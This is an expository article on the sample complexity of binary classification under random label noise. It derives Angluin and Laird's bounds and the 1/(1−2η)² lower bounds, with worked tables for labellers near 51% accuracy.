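# How many examples learning needs when random label noise nears one half

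## Learning from examples whose labels are flipped at random

In supervised learning, a program infers a general rule from labeled examples. The task is called binary classification when each label takes one of two values, such as spam or not spam. The simplest theory assumes that every label is correct, but real labels are less reliable. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, broken sensors and deliberate corruption of the data among the causes of wrong labels. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have asked how much a program can still learn from such labels and how many more examples it needs.

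Suppose a labeller knows the right answer to every yes-or-no question, but a random process reverses 49 in every 100 answers. Among 1,000 of these labels, about 510 are right and 490 wrong, a surplus of 20. The mistakes have no pattern, but the right answers all follow from one rule. A student capable of expressing that rule can look for it by finding the rule that fits the labels slightly better than any other rule does. With enough labels, the student can be right 99% of the time, or 99.9%, whereas a student who reproduced the labeller's behaviour, mistakes included, would be right only 51% of the time.

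Researchers call the labeller in this setup a weak supervisor (a person or model whose labels are better than chance but often wrong) and the more capable learner a strong student. How many labels are enough depends on what the student has to achieve, so we need to define that first.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant proposed the usual definition of learning from examples, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. The learner receives labeled inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution D. An unknown true rule from a known class determines the labels. After some number of examples, the learner must choose a rule of its own. The clean error of that rule is the probability that it disagrees with the true rule on a new input from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean error must be below a tolerance ε, whichever rule in the class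 is the true one and whatever D is. The tolerance ε is needed because some inputs are so rare that no reasonable sample contains them. The confidence parameter δ, the allowed probability of failure, covers the chance of a very unrepresentative sample.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the definition with a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official sees each traveller, then learns from a thorough search whether that person is a smuggler. If identifying smugglers 80% of the time is good enough, ε is 0.2. If the service wants to be 98% sure that one training period will achieve that accuracy, δ is 0.02. The sample complexity is the smallest number of searches with which any method can meet both requirements.

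With correct labels and a class of N rules, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples suffice if the learner picks any rule that agrees with all of them. Call a rule bad if its clean error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). When m is (1/ε) ln(N/δ), e^(−εm) equals δ/N. The class contains fewer than N bad rules because the true rule is not bad, so the probability that any bad rule agrees with all m examples is below δ.

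For the customs official with 1,000 candidate rules, this comes to 55 searches, and with a million rules, 89. The number of searches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a student can consider a very large range of possibilities.

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so ln N is infinite and can't measure their richness. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d replaces it. This is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider the rules on a line that label points positive inside an interval and negative outside it. These rules can label any two points in all four ways, because an interval can contain both points, neither, only the left one or only the right one. They can't label three points in every way, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.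 The dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals. Labelling d points in every possible way takes at least 2^d different rules, so a finite class of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N. For a million rules, that limit is 19.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* showed that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning with a guarantee that holds for every distribution. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* proved that, up to a constant factor, any learner needs at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε correctly labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension. The paper compares this with an upper bound that is larger only by a factor of ln(1/ε) on the second term. So with clean labels, halving the error takes roughly twice as many examples.

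### Random classification noise

A learner that picks a rule agreeing with every example can fail once a single label is wrong, because there may be no such rule. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, give an example using a method that works when all labels are correct. The true rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. The method starts with every possible condition and deletes any that a positive example violates. If a negative example is mislabeled as positive, the method deletes one or more conditions that belong to the true rule and never restores them.

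*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) credits Angluin and Laird with the simplest formal model of label errors, random classification noise. Each input is drawn from D as before, and the learner sees the correct label with probability 1 − η and the opposite label with probability η. The noise rate η is the same for every input, and errors are independent across examples. A labeller with 51% accuracy has η = 0.49. The learner trains on the noisy labels but must still come within ε of the true rule.

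Learning is impossible at η = 1/2. The learner then sees inputs from D labelled by fair coin tosses, whatever the true rule is, so no amount of data or computing time can help it choose between rules. Labels become informative again when η is above one half. A labeller known to be right 40% of the time is as useful as one who is right 60% of the time, because the learner can flip every label. The theory therefore covers only η below one half.

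If each label is flipped with probability η, the edge ρ = 1 − 2η measures how far the noise rate is from one half. It is the probability of a right label minus the probability of a wrong one, so it is 0.2 for a labeller with 60% accuracy and 0.02 for one with 51%. A noisy label is equivalent to one that is correct with probability ρ and otherwise chosen by a fair coin toss. At 51% accuracy, about 98 labels in 100 are therefore coin tosses and two are reliable. If the learner could tell which two, it would need 50 times as many labels as it would if they were all clean. Because it can't, it needs far more than 50 times as many.

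This kind of noise changes only the labels. Each input appears as often in training as it will in use, so a mistake on a common input counts as much in training as it will in use. Angluin and Laird thought the model suitable where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, unreliable one classifies them. They contrasted it with a noisy transmission line, which can corrupt the inputs as well. The learner would then see inputs from a different distribution, and a rule that did well on them might do badly on the real ones.

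Corrupting the inputs can do much more damage when it is deliberate. Diochnos describes a theorem of Kearns and Li about an adversary who, with probability η on each example, can replace both the input and the label with anything. Once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee a clean error below ε. For a tolerance of 10%, that limit is about 9%. With random label flips, learning is still possible even at a noise rate of 49.9%.

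The formal definition gives the learner an upper bound on the noise rate η and lets the number of examples grow as any polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), with the bound used in place of η. When 51% of the labels are correct, 1/(1 − 2η) is 50, so a polynomial could mean 50 times as many labels or 50³ = 125,000 times as many. The exponent therefore has a large effect on the cost of labeling.

### Why the edge enters as a square

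A coin example shows why the power is 2. Suppose a labeller with 60% accuracy answers the same question repeatedly, making independent random errors. The answers behave like flips of a coin that lands on "yes" 60% of the time if the true answer is "yes", and 40% of the time if it is "no". The student has to work out which coin it is watching, and does so by taking the majority answer.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of flips. It bounds how far an average of independent observations can stray: in k flips, the probability that the share of "yes" exceeds its long-run value by t or more is at most e^(−2kt²), and the same bound holds for falling short. The long-run value lies ρ/2 away from one half, so the majority misleads only if the share strays by at least that much. Putting t = ρ/2 gives a probability of error of at most e^(−kρ²/2), and this falls to δ once

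k = 2 ln(1/δ) / ρ².

da Silveira and Smid (2020), in *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin*, give the same formula in terms of half the edge. Worked out for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it yields:

| Accuracy of labeller | Noise rate η | Edge ρ | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.2 | 150 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.1 | 600 |
| 51% | 0.49 | 0.02 | 14,979 |
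| 50.1% | 0.499 | 0.002 | 1,497,867 |

Going from 60% to 51% accuracy divides the edge by ten and multiplies the number of flips needed by a hundred. After k flips, the expected surplus of right answers over wrong ones is kρ, and chance typically moves the actual surplus up or down by about √k. The expected surplus grows faster than the fluctuation and exceeds it once k is greater than 1/ρ². At 51% accuracy, 100 flips give an expected surplus of 2 and a typical fluctuation of 10, so the surplus is too small to distinguish from chance. After 10,000 flips, the expected surplus is 200 and the typical fluctuation is 100.

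Hoeffding's inequality somewhat overestimates the number of flips needed. The usual normal approximation gives about 65 flips at 60% accuracy and 6,800 at 51%, again a ratio of about a hundred. As da Silveira and Smid point out, any procedure for telling the coin from one with the opposite bias needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ρ² flips in the worst case, so a cleverer way of reading the flips can't avoid the 1/ρ² growth.

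The formula assumes that the student knows the edge. The paper contributes a procedure for a student who doesn't. It starts with a large guess for the edge, flips the coin enough times to test that guess, and halves the guess whenever the result is unclear. This adds a term of order log log(1/ρ)/ρ² to the expected number of flips. The addition is minor because the double logarithm grows very slowly as ρ shrinks.

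A student learning a rule will rarely get 15,000 labels for one input, so it has to use candidate rules to pool labels from different inputs. Suppose two candidate rules remain, and they disagree on one input in ten. Only labels for that tenth help the student choose between them. If each label is correct only 51% of the time, the student needs about 15,000 labels from that tenth, which means collecting around 150,000 in total. With clean labels, one example on which the rules disagree would be enough, and 29 examples would include at least one with 95% probability.

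### Random errors and patterned ones

We have to answer two questions separately: how many labels a strong student needs if its supervisor's errors are random, and whether a real supervisor's errors are random.

The number of labels needed should grow as 1/(1 − 2η)², as in the coin example, and Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that this growth is enough for any finite class of rules. When only 51% of labels are correct, this factor is 2,500, so learning takes many labels, but a finite number is still enough.

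Errors with a pattern need not average out. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, whose true labels are both positive. Input a turns up 10% of the time and b 90%. The labeller is wrong on a with probability 0.6 and on b with probability 0.48, so the average noise rate is 0.492, which is below one half. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule "b is positive, a is negative" disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements will settle on the false one, and more labels will make that outcome more certain.

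The noise rate of 0.6 on input a causes the problem, because most labels there are wrong and the average noise rate doesn't show it. Noise that varies from input to input is less harmful if its rate stays below one half everywhere, since the majority label is then correct on every input. Diochnos calls this case Massart noise and finds it more realistic than a uniform rate, because human experts find some cases harder than others. A supervisor's overall accuracy therefore does not determine what a student can learn from it. A labeller who is right 90% of the time might be wrong about the same tenth of the inputs every time, and more labels from that labeller would never expose the mistake unless none of the student's candidate rules could reproduce it.

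## Angluin and Laird's bound and its first improvement, 1987 to 1988

Early results on learning from faulty examples gave little reason to expect that a learner could cope with very noisy labels. In 1985, Valiant adapted one of his algorithms to tolerate malicious errors, but only at rates well below ε. Kearns and Li quote his suggestion that learning is "only feasible with very low error rates" in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their ε/(1 + ε) limit, described earlier and first circulated in 1987, confirmed this for malicious errors.

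Diochnos gives a short version of the proof with only two inputs, a common one that has probability 1 − ε and a rare one that has probability ε. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one, so a learner that gets the rare input wrong has a clean error of ε, which is too high. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it shows the learner the rare input with the wrong label. If ε = 0.1 and the adversary gets a turn with probability 1/11, correctly labeled examples of the rare input make up 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 of the data, and the adversary's examples make up another 1/11. The rare input then appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true, so more data can't help.

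The adversary succeeds by concentrating its errors on a rare input, whereas random flips fall on all inputs in proportion to how often they occur. At a noise rate of 40%, the rare input still has the right label 60% of the time, and a learner that sees it often enough can take the majority label. Angluin and Laird turned this observation into a guarantee for any finite class of rules and any noise rate below one half. They mention that Shackelford and Volper found the same theorem independently in 1987.

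The guarantee requires both positive and negative examples. Kearns and Li considered a learner that receives only examples reported as positive, a fraction η of which are really negative. If this learner has only an upper bound on the noise rate, then for most classes of interest it can't tolerate rates of ε/(1 + ε) or more, even though the errors are random.

### Why the true rule still has the fewest disagreements

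With clean labels, the learner could pick any rule that agreed with every example. Angluin and Laird replaced this with minimum disagreement: the learner picks the rule that conflicts with the fewest noisy labels. To see why this works, consider a rule with clean error e. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations:

- The rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η).
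- The rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η.

The disagreement rate is the sum of these probabilities:

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)e.

The true rule has e = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Any other rule disagrees with more of them, and the excess is proportional to its clean error. Noise brings the disagreement rates closer together but leaves the rules in the same order. Diochnos points out that the best rule in the class still has the lowest expected disagreement rate even if the class doesn't contain the true rule.

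A bad rule, meaning one whose clean error is at least ε, has a disagreement rate at least ε(1 − 2η) above that of the true rule. When ε is 5%, this gap is 5 percentage points with clean labels, 1 point when 60% of the labels are right, and 0.1 points when 51% are right. At 51%, the learner has to distinguish a rule that disagrees with 49% of the labels from one that disagrees with 49.1%.

The same comparison explains why malicious errors are so much more harmful. An adversary can make every corrupted example conflict with the true rule and agree with a bad one. The true rule's disagreement rate can then be as high as η, while a bad rule's can be as low as ε(1 − η). The true rule is sure to have the lower rate only if η < ε(1 − η), or equivalently η < ε/(1 + ε).

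### How many examples are enough

The learner sees only a sample, so it compares rules by their observed disagreement rates. The gap is s = ε(1 − 2η). If the true rule's observed rate is less than s/2 above its expected value, and each bad rule's is less than s/2 below its own, the true rule stays below the midpoint of the gap and every bad rule stays above it. The rule with the fewest disagreements then can't be bad.

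Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the number of coin flips earlier, also limits the probability of these deviations. With m examples, the probability that any one rule's rate strays by s/2 in the harmful direction is at most e^(−ms²/2). There are N rules, so keeping each of these probabilities below δ/(2N) keeps the total below δ. This leads to Angluin and Laird's bound:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

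The learner knows in advance an upper bound η_b on the noise rate η. Using η_b in place of η can only increase the number of examples required. The learner needs η_b to decide how many examples to collect, but it can count disagreements and choose a rule without knowing anything about the noise rate.

The square comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as it did for the coin. The gap is ε(1 − 2η), so both the tolerance and the edge are squared, although the tolerance doesn't have to be.

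### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Angluin and Laird report that Laird's 1987 dissertation contains a lower bound and a better upper bound, which grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Laird also published a book on the subject, *Learning from good and bad data* (1988). The derivation below gives the same improvement in the tolerance ε, but its constants may differ from Laird's.

A bad rule may give the same answer as the true rule on most examples. A wrong label on one of these adds one disagreement to both rules' counts, so only the examples on which the rules differ affect which rule has fewer. On each example where they differ, the noisy label agrees with the true rule with probability 1 − η and with the bad rule with probability η. The bad rule can match or beat the true rule only if at least half of the labels on these examples are wrong.

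A Chernoff bound limits the probability of that. Suppose the rules differ on k examples. Give each wrong label the weight t = √((1 − η)/η), which is greater than 1, and each right label the weight 1/t. If at least half the labels are wrong, the product of the k weights is at least 1. The probability of this is therefore no greater than the average value of the product. For a single label, the average weight is

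ηt + (1 − η)/t = 2√(η(1 − η)) = √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ = 1 − 2η is the edge. For k independent labels, the average product is this number to the power k.

The number k is itself random. Each example has probability e of being one on which the rules differ, in which case it contributes a factor of √(1 − ρ²) on average. Otherwise it contributes a factor of 1. Since e is at least ε, the probability that the bad rule matches or beats the true rule over m examples is at most

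(1 − ε(1 − √(1 − ρ²)))^m ≤ e^(−mε(1 − √(1 − ρ²))).

There are fewer than N bad rules, so it is enough to make this probability δ/N. Solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − √(1 − ρ²))).

With clean labels, ρ is 1 and the square root is zero, so the formula reduces to the noise-free (1/ε) ln(N/δ). When the noise rate is close to one half, √(1 − ρ²) is about 1 − ρ²/2, and the formula becomes about 2 ln(N/δ)/(ερ²). The bound still grows as the inverse square of the edge ρ, but it now grows as 1/ε in the tolerance instead of 1/ε².

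Angluin and Laird's proof needs more examples because it estimates each rule's disagreement rate separately. It therefore allows for chance variation in all the labels, including those on inputs where a bad rule and the true rule agree, which affect both rules equally. At a tolerance of 5%, the two may agree on as many as 95% of inputs, so most of that variation is irrelevant to comparing them.

The saving depends on the class containing the true rule. If even the best available rule makes mistakes, a worse rule may disagree with it on far more than a fraction ε of inputs and be right on nearly half of those. The learner then has to detect a small difference among a large number of examples. Estimating every rate separately still finds a rule whose clean error is within ε of the best available rule's.

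### What the two bounds cost

The table gives the values of both formulas for a class of a million rules when ε = δ = 0.05 and the learner knows the noise rate exactly, so η_b = η.

| Noise rate η | Edge ρ | Examples, bound with 1/ε² | Examples, bound with 1/ε | Multiple of the clean-label number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14,000 | 336 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 56,000 | 2,510 | 7.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 350,000 | 16,600 | 49 |
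| 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.4 million | 67,100 | 200 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 35 million | 1.68 million | 5,000 |
| 0.499 | 0.002 | 3.5 billion | 168 million | 500,000 |

The last column divides the 1/ε bound by 336, the number of examples that suffice when labels are clean. At 51% accuracy, the ratio is 5,000, which is twice 1/ρ² because the approximate formula has a factor of 2.

Under both bounds, lowering label accuracy from 60% to 51% requires about a hundred times as many labels. At 51% accuracy, the 1/ε bound is about 21 times smaller than the 1/ε² bound, and the gap would widen if less error were allowed. For a clean error of 1% instead of 5%, the 1/ε² bound rises 25-fold to 875 million labels, while the 1/ε bound rises fivefold to 8.4 million.

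We can check the figure of 1.68 million against the coin example. A rule with a clean error of exactly 5% differs from the true rule on about 84,000 of these examples. If the labels are 51% accurate, the true rule should match about 1,680 more of those labels than the bad rule does. Chance typically moves this difference by about 290, so the bad rule matches more labels only if chance moves the difference nearly six times that far. The margin must be this large because a million rules each have a chance to beat the true rule by luck.

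The number of rival rules affects how many examples are needed much less than label noise does. With only one rival and labels that are 51% accurate, the same formula gives about 300,000 examples, and a million rivals increase that by a factor of only 5.6. Laird also showed that infinite classes with a finite VC dimension can be learned under this noise.

### Estimating the noise rate from the noisy labels

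In practice, the labeller's error rate η may be unknown. Angluin and Laird showed that the learner can find a usable η_b from the noisy labels alone, provided the class contains the true rule. The true rule's expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is η, and no other rule has a lower expected rate, so the lowest rate observed in a large sample is close to η.

The difficulty is deciding how large the sample should be. If η is 0.499, an estimate with an error of 0.01 doesn't even show that the noise rate is below one half. The procedure therefore starts with a guess of 1/4 and then tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. In round r, the guess is 1/2 − 2^(−(r+1)), and the learner does the following:

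1. Draw a new sample large enough to estimate every rule's disagreement rate to within 2^(−(r+2)).
2. Find the smallest observed disagreement rate.
3. Stop if this rate is below the guess by more than 2^(−(r+2)). Otherwise, move to the next guess.

The margin in step 3 is as large as the possible estimation error, so the procedure is unlikely to stop while its guess is still too low. Each guess is twice as close to one half as the last, so each round needs about four times as many examples. The final round therefore uses most of the examples, and the total grows as ln(N/(δ(1 − 2η)))/(1 − 2η)². This total doesn't depend on ε, because the learner is only measuring the noise and doesn't yet need an accurate rule.

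Suppose the true noise rate is 0.49, with the same million rules and δ = 0.05. With at least 95% probability, the procedure stops by the seventh round with a valid guess. With Diochnos's sample sizes, seven rounds take about 3.9 million examples, more than the 1.68 million that would be enough to learn the rule if the noise rate were known.

Rounding the guess further increases the number of examples required. The seventh guess is 0.496, which corresponds to an edge of 0.0078 instead of 0.02. Using it in Angluin and Laird's bound raises the requirement from 35 million examples to 229 million. Diochnos proves that, when the procedure succeeds, the true rate is at most four times as far from one half as the guess. The requirement therefore increases by at most a factor of 16, and it still grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

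### When the noise rate differs between inputs

The analysis so far has used one noise rate for all inputs. Letting the rate vary explains why the false rule has the lower disagreement rate in Angluin and Laird's example with the inputs a and b. If η(x) is the noise rate on input x, a rule's disagreement rate is the average noise rate plus the sum of x's probability times 1 − 2η(x) over all inputs x that the rule gets wrong. An error on x therefore raises the disagreement rate if η(x) is below one half and lowers it if η(x) is above one half.

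The false rule is wrong only on input a, which appears in 10% of examples and has a noise rate of 0.6. This mistake changes the disagreement rate by 0.1 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.02, from 49.2% to 47.2%. Only labels for a distinguish the two rules, and 60% of them match the false rule. By the coin formula, 150 of these labels, or about 1,500 examples in total, are enough for the learner to settle on the false rule with 95% confidence.

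Estimating the noise rate wouldn't reveal the problem either. The smallest disagreement rate is 47.2%, so the learner would conclude that the labels are slightly more accurate than they are. Angluin and Laird used the example to distinguish their aim from that of Vapnik, who had analysed a similar method in 1982. Vapnik wanted the rule that best predicts the labels as given, noise included, which here is the false rule. A learner looking for the true rule can't identify it from the labels alone.

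If the noise rate varies but never exceeds some η_b below one half, every mistake a rule makes raises its disagreement rate. A bad rule is wrong with probability at least ε, so its disagreement rate is at least ε(1 − 2η_b) above the true rule's. This is the same gap as under uniform noise at rate η_b, and the same number of examples is enough.

Diochnos considers an adversary who can affect only the labels. For each example, with probability η, the adversary may choose whether to flip the label. Minimum disagreement needs no more examples in this case than when every such label is flipped. The adversary can't choose which inputs appear, and on average most labels for every input remain correct.

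### The cost of finding the best rule

These results cover the number of examples needed, not the computation needed to find the rule with the fewest disagreements. For a small class, the learner can check every rule. If each rule requires some subset of 20 yes-or-no conditions to hold, the class has 2²⁰ rules, about a million. With 100 conditions, it has about 10³⁰, and checking every rule becomes infeasible, although the 1/ε bound increases by a factor of only 4.3.

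Angluin and Laird proved that even for these simple rules, which they call products of positive literals, deciding whether any rule has at most c disagreements with a given sample is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem is unlikely to exist, because it could also be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, and nobody has found a way to do that.

Their proof shows that the task includes a known NP-complete problem, vertex cover. Given a network of points joined by lines, the problem is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. The translation uses one condition for each point and two kinds of example:

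- For each point, there is a positive example in which only that point's condition fails. A rule that includes the condition disagrees with this example.
- For each line, there are many copies of a negative example in which only the conditions for its two ends fail. A rule disagrees with all the copies unless it includes at least one of the two conditions.

Because of the copies, leaving out a line would add too many disagreements, so the best rule includes at least one end of each line. That rule has one disagreement for each condition it includes, so finding the rule with the fewest disagreements means finding the smallest set of points that covers every line.

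For some classes, minimizing disagreement is easy. Diochnos gives the example of rules that depend only on how many of n yes-or-no attributes are "yes". The learner groups the examples by that number and takes the majority label in each group, which requires only one pass through the data.

The hardness result also applies only to learning by finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the sample. A learner needs a rule with a small clean error, which need not be the one with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird used this freedom in an efficient algorithm for k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause has at most k alternatives, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". Products of positive literals are a special case with one alternative per clause.

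The algorithm tests the clauses one at a time instead of testing whole formulas. With 20 variables and k = 2, there are at most 41² = 1,681 clauses, although the number of ways to combine them is astronomical. It works as follows:

1. **Set aside clauses that are almost never false.** Including or omitting them makes little difference to the final rule.
2. **For each remaining clause, look at the examples on which it is false.** If the clause belongs to the true formula, all these examples are really negative, so any positive labels are mistakes and make up a fraction η. If a share q of the examples are really positive, the fraction of positive labels is η + (1 − 2η)q.
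3. **Estimate η.** One estimate is the lowest fraction of positive labels found for any clause in step 2. This fails if none of those clauses belongs to the true formula, but then almost every input is really positive, and the overall fraction of negative labels is close to η. The algorithm uses the smaller of the two estimates.
4. **Keep the clauses whose fraction of positive labels is close to the estimate.** Discard those for which it is clearly higher.

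The algorithm repairs the method that permanently deletes a clause as soon as one positive example violates it. It removes a clause only when there are too many violations for noise to explain, so a single wrong label no longer matters. Its running time is polynomial in n^k, 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and 1/(1 − 2η_b), where n is the number of variables.

Step 2 uses the same formula as minimum disagreement, with q in place of the clean error, but the learner applies it to hundreds or thousands of clauses instead of an exponential number of rules. This shortcut works only if the learner can judge the parts of a rule separately. Angluin and Laird left open whether any class can be learned efficiently from clean labels but not from labels with a reasonable level of noise.

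## Lower bounds, 1993 to 2006, and why the squared factor cannot be avoided

Minimum disagreement can take an impractical amount of computing, and even with unlimited computing, its bound is about 2 ln(N/δ)/(ερ²) labels when the edge ρ is small. During the 1990s, several researchers proved that no learner can replace the factor 1/ρ² with 1/ρ. With 1/ρ, lowering label accuracy from 60% to 51% would multiply the number of labels by ten instead of a hundred.

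A lower bound has to hold for every possible learner, so its proof can't rely on a single learning problem. Zhang (2019) points out in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity* that a learner could ignore the data and always output the rule that is right for that problem. The proof therefore has to use at least two candidate rules and show that no learner does well on all of them.

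### Two rules that differ on one input

The simplest case reuses the setup from the proof about malicious errors, in which two rules disagree only on a rare input, which appears with probability ε. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, tell the learner both rules, the probability of each input and the noise rate, so it only has to find out which rule is true.

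Labels for the common input say nothing about this. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on the two rules. Each label for the rare input multiplies the odds in favour of the rule it agrees with by (1 − η)/η. At 51% accuracy, that factor is 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. The logarithm of the odds moves towards the true rule by ln((1 − η)/η) when the label is right, and away from it by the same amount when the label is wrong. The average movement per label is therefore

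(1 − η) ln((1 − η)/η) − η ln((1 − η)/η) = (1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η).

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's distributions under the two rules. When η is close to one half, ln((1 − η)/η) is about 2ρ, so the divergence is about 2ρ².

The edge ρ appears twice in this product. A single label moves the log-odds by only about 2ρ, because both rules are almost equally likely to produce it. Most of these movements also cancel, because right labels outnumber wrong ones by only a fraction ρ of the total.

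Two standard facts about the divergence turn this into a lower bound. The divergences of independent examples add up, and no way of processing the examples can increase the total. The learner's final choice is one way of processing them. If the learner picks the wrong rule with probability at most δ, whichever rule is true, its choice behaves like a single label with a noise rate of at most δ. The divergence of that choice is at least (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ). Each example shows the rare input with probability ε, so m examples supply mε(1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η). Hence

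m ≥ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η)).

Gentile and Helmbold reach the same expression by a slightly different route. For small δ and ρ, it is about ln(1/δ)/(2ερ²).

When labels are 51% accurate, the learner needs at least 3,300 labels for the rare input to reach 95% confidence. If that input makes up 5% of the data, the learner needs at least 66,000 examples. The upper bound for a single rival rule was about 300,000, or 4.5 times as many. Part of the gap comes from the lower bound. A learner that could stop as soon as the odds reached 19 to 1 would use about 3,300 labels on average, but one that fixes the number in advance needs about 6,800 by the normal approximation. Both numbers grow as 1/ρ².

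Zhang's lecture notes prove a similar bound by analyzing the best possible learner. Le Cam's method shows that, averaged over the two rules, no procedure makes fewer errors than choosing the rule under which the observed labels are more probable. In this example, that is the rule most of the labels agree with, so majority voting is optimal. Zhang then uses Slud's inequality to find a lower bound on the probability that the majority is wrong. Slud's inequality gives a minimum probability of a large deviation, whereas Hoeffding's gives a maximum.

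### How many bits a noisy label carries

A learner needs more information when there are more candidate rules, and Gentile and Helmbold measure that information in bits. Suppose the class contains N rules, and no hypothesis is within ε of two of them. A learner that reaches a clean error below ε has identified the true rule, which takes log₂ N bits if all N are equally likely. If the learner may fail with probability δ, Fano's inequality shows that it still needs at least (1 − δ) log₂(N − 1) − 1 bits.

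All this information has to come from the labels, because the inputs have the same distribution whichever rule is true. One label holds at most one bit. Some of that bit is pure noise: even a learner that knew the true rule couldn't predict whether a particular label had been flipped. The entropy function

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

measures this uncertainty in bits. A label therefore carries at most 1 − H(η) bits about the rule. The same quantity is the capacity of a communication line that flips each transmitted bit with probability η, so we can think of the labeller as a very noisy line through which a description of the true rule has to pass. The number of labels must satisfy

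m ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂(N − 1) − 1) / (1 − H(η)).

Entropy peaks at η = 1/2, and its curve is flat at the peak. A small step away from one half therefore lowers it only by an amount proportional to the square of the step. Expanding the formula gives

1 − H(η) ≈ ρ²/(2 ln 2).

At η = 0.49, the capacity is 0.0004/1.386, or about 0.0003 bits per label. Picking out one rule from about a million takes 20 bits. Dividing 20 by the unrounded capacity gives at least 69,000 labels. If the learner may fail 5% of the time, Fano's inequality lowers the requirement to 18 bits, or about 62,000 labels.

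The table gives both kinds of minimum, with 95% confidence for the two-rule case.

| Accuracy of labeller | Edge ρ | Fewest labels on which two rules differ | Most bits per label | Fewest labels for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 33 | 0.029 | 690 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 133 | 0.0072 | 2,800 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 3,300 | 0.00029 | 69,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 331,000 | 0.0000029 | 6.9 million |

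A clean label can carry one bit of information, about as much as 34 labels with 60% accuracy or 3,500 labels with 51% accuracy.

These minimums hold even if the learner chooses which inputs the labeller sees. Gentile and Helmbold allow each choice to depend on all the earlier answers. With clean labels, choosing inputs can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. To find a threshold on a line, a learner can ask about the midpoint, discard half the positions and repeat, so 20 questions are enough to choose among a million positions. In the two-rule case, also with clean labels, one question about the rare input identifies the correct rule.

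If the answers are 51% accurate, the learner would have to ask about that input at least 3,300 times, and the errors would have to be independent. Choosing the inputs removes the factor 1/ε, because the learner no longer has to wait for the rare input to turn up, but the factor 1/ρ² remains because the answers are just as unreliable.

### Classes with VC dimension d

For a learner that can't choose its inputs, the two-rule bound contains 1/ε but doesn't depend on the richness of the class. The information bound depends on richness but doesn't contain 1/ε. Using a less even distribution of inputs gives a bound that depends on both.

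Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, describe one such distribution for clean labels. One input has probability 1 − 4ε, and d others share the remaining 4ε equally. The class can label these d rare inputs in every possible way, so the label of one gives no information about the rest. A learner with a clean error of at most ε must label at least three quarters of them correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right, and reaching three quarters takes roughly 0.19 bits of information per rare input.

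With random label noise, a training example in this construction shows a rare input with probability 4ε, and its label then carries at most 1 − H(η) bits. Each example therefore supplies at most 4ε(1 − H(η)) bits on average. The learner needs about 0.19d bits, so it needs at least on the order of d/(ερ²) examples. Gentile and Helmbold prove the noisy version with slightly different probabilities.

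Suppose there are 1,000 rare inputs and ε = δ = 0.05. After allowing for the 5% chance of failure, the learner needs about 179 bits of information. That takes at least 900 examples if the labels are clean, 31,000 if the labels are 60% accurate, and 3.1 million if they are 51% accurate.

Hans Ulrich Simon had already proved the bound of order d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) in 1993, using the central limit theorem. In 1996, Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur proved the part that depends on confidence, which is of order ln(1/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²). Together, the two results show that every learner needs at least a constant times

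(d + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

examples in the worst case.

The upper bound is close to this. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises Laird's result from finite classes to any class of VC dimension d, showing that minimum disagreement succeeds with order d/(εΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here Δ = 1/2 − η is half the edge, so the bound differs from d/(ερ²) only by a factor of 4.

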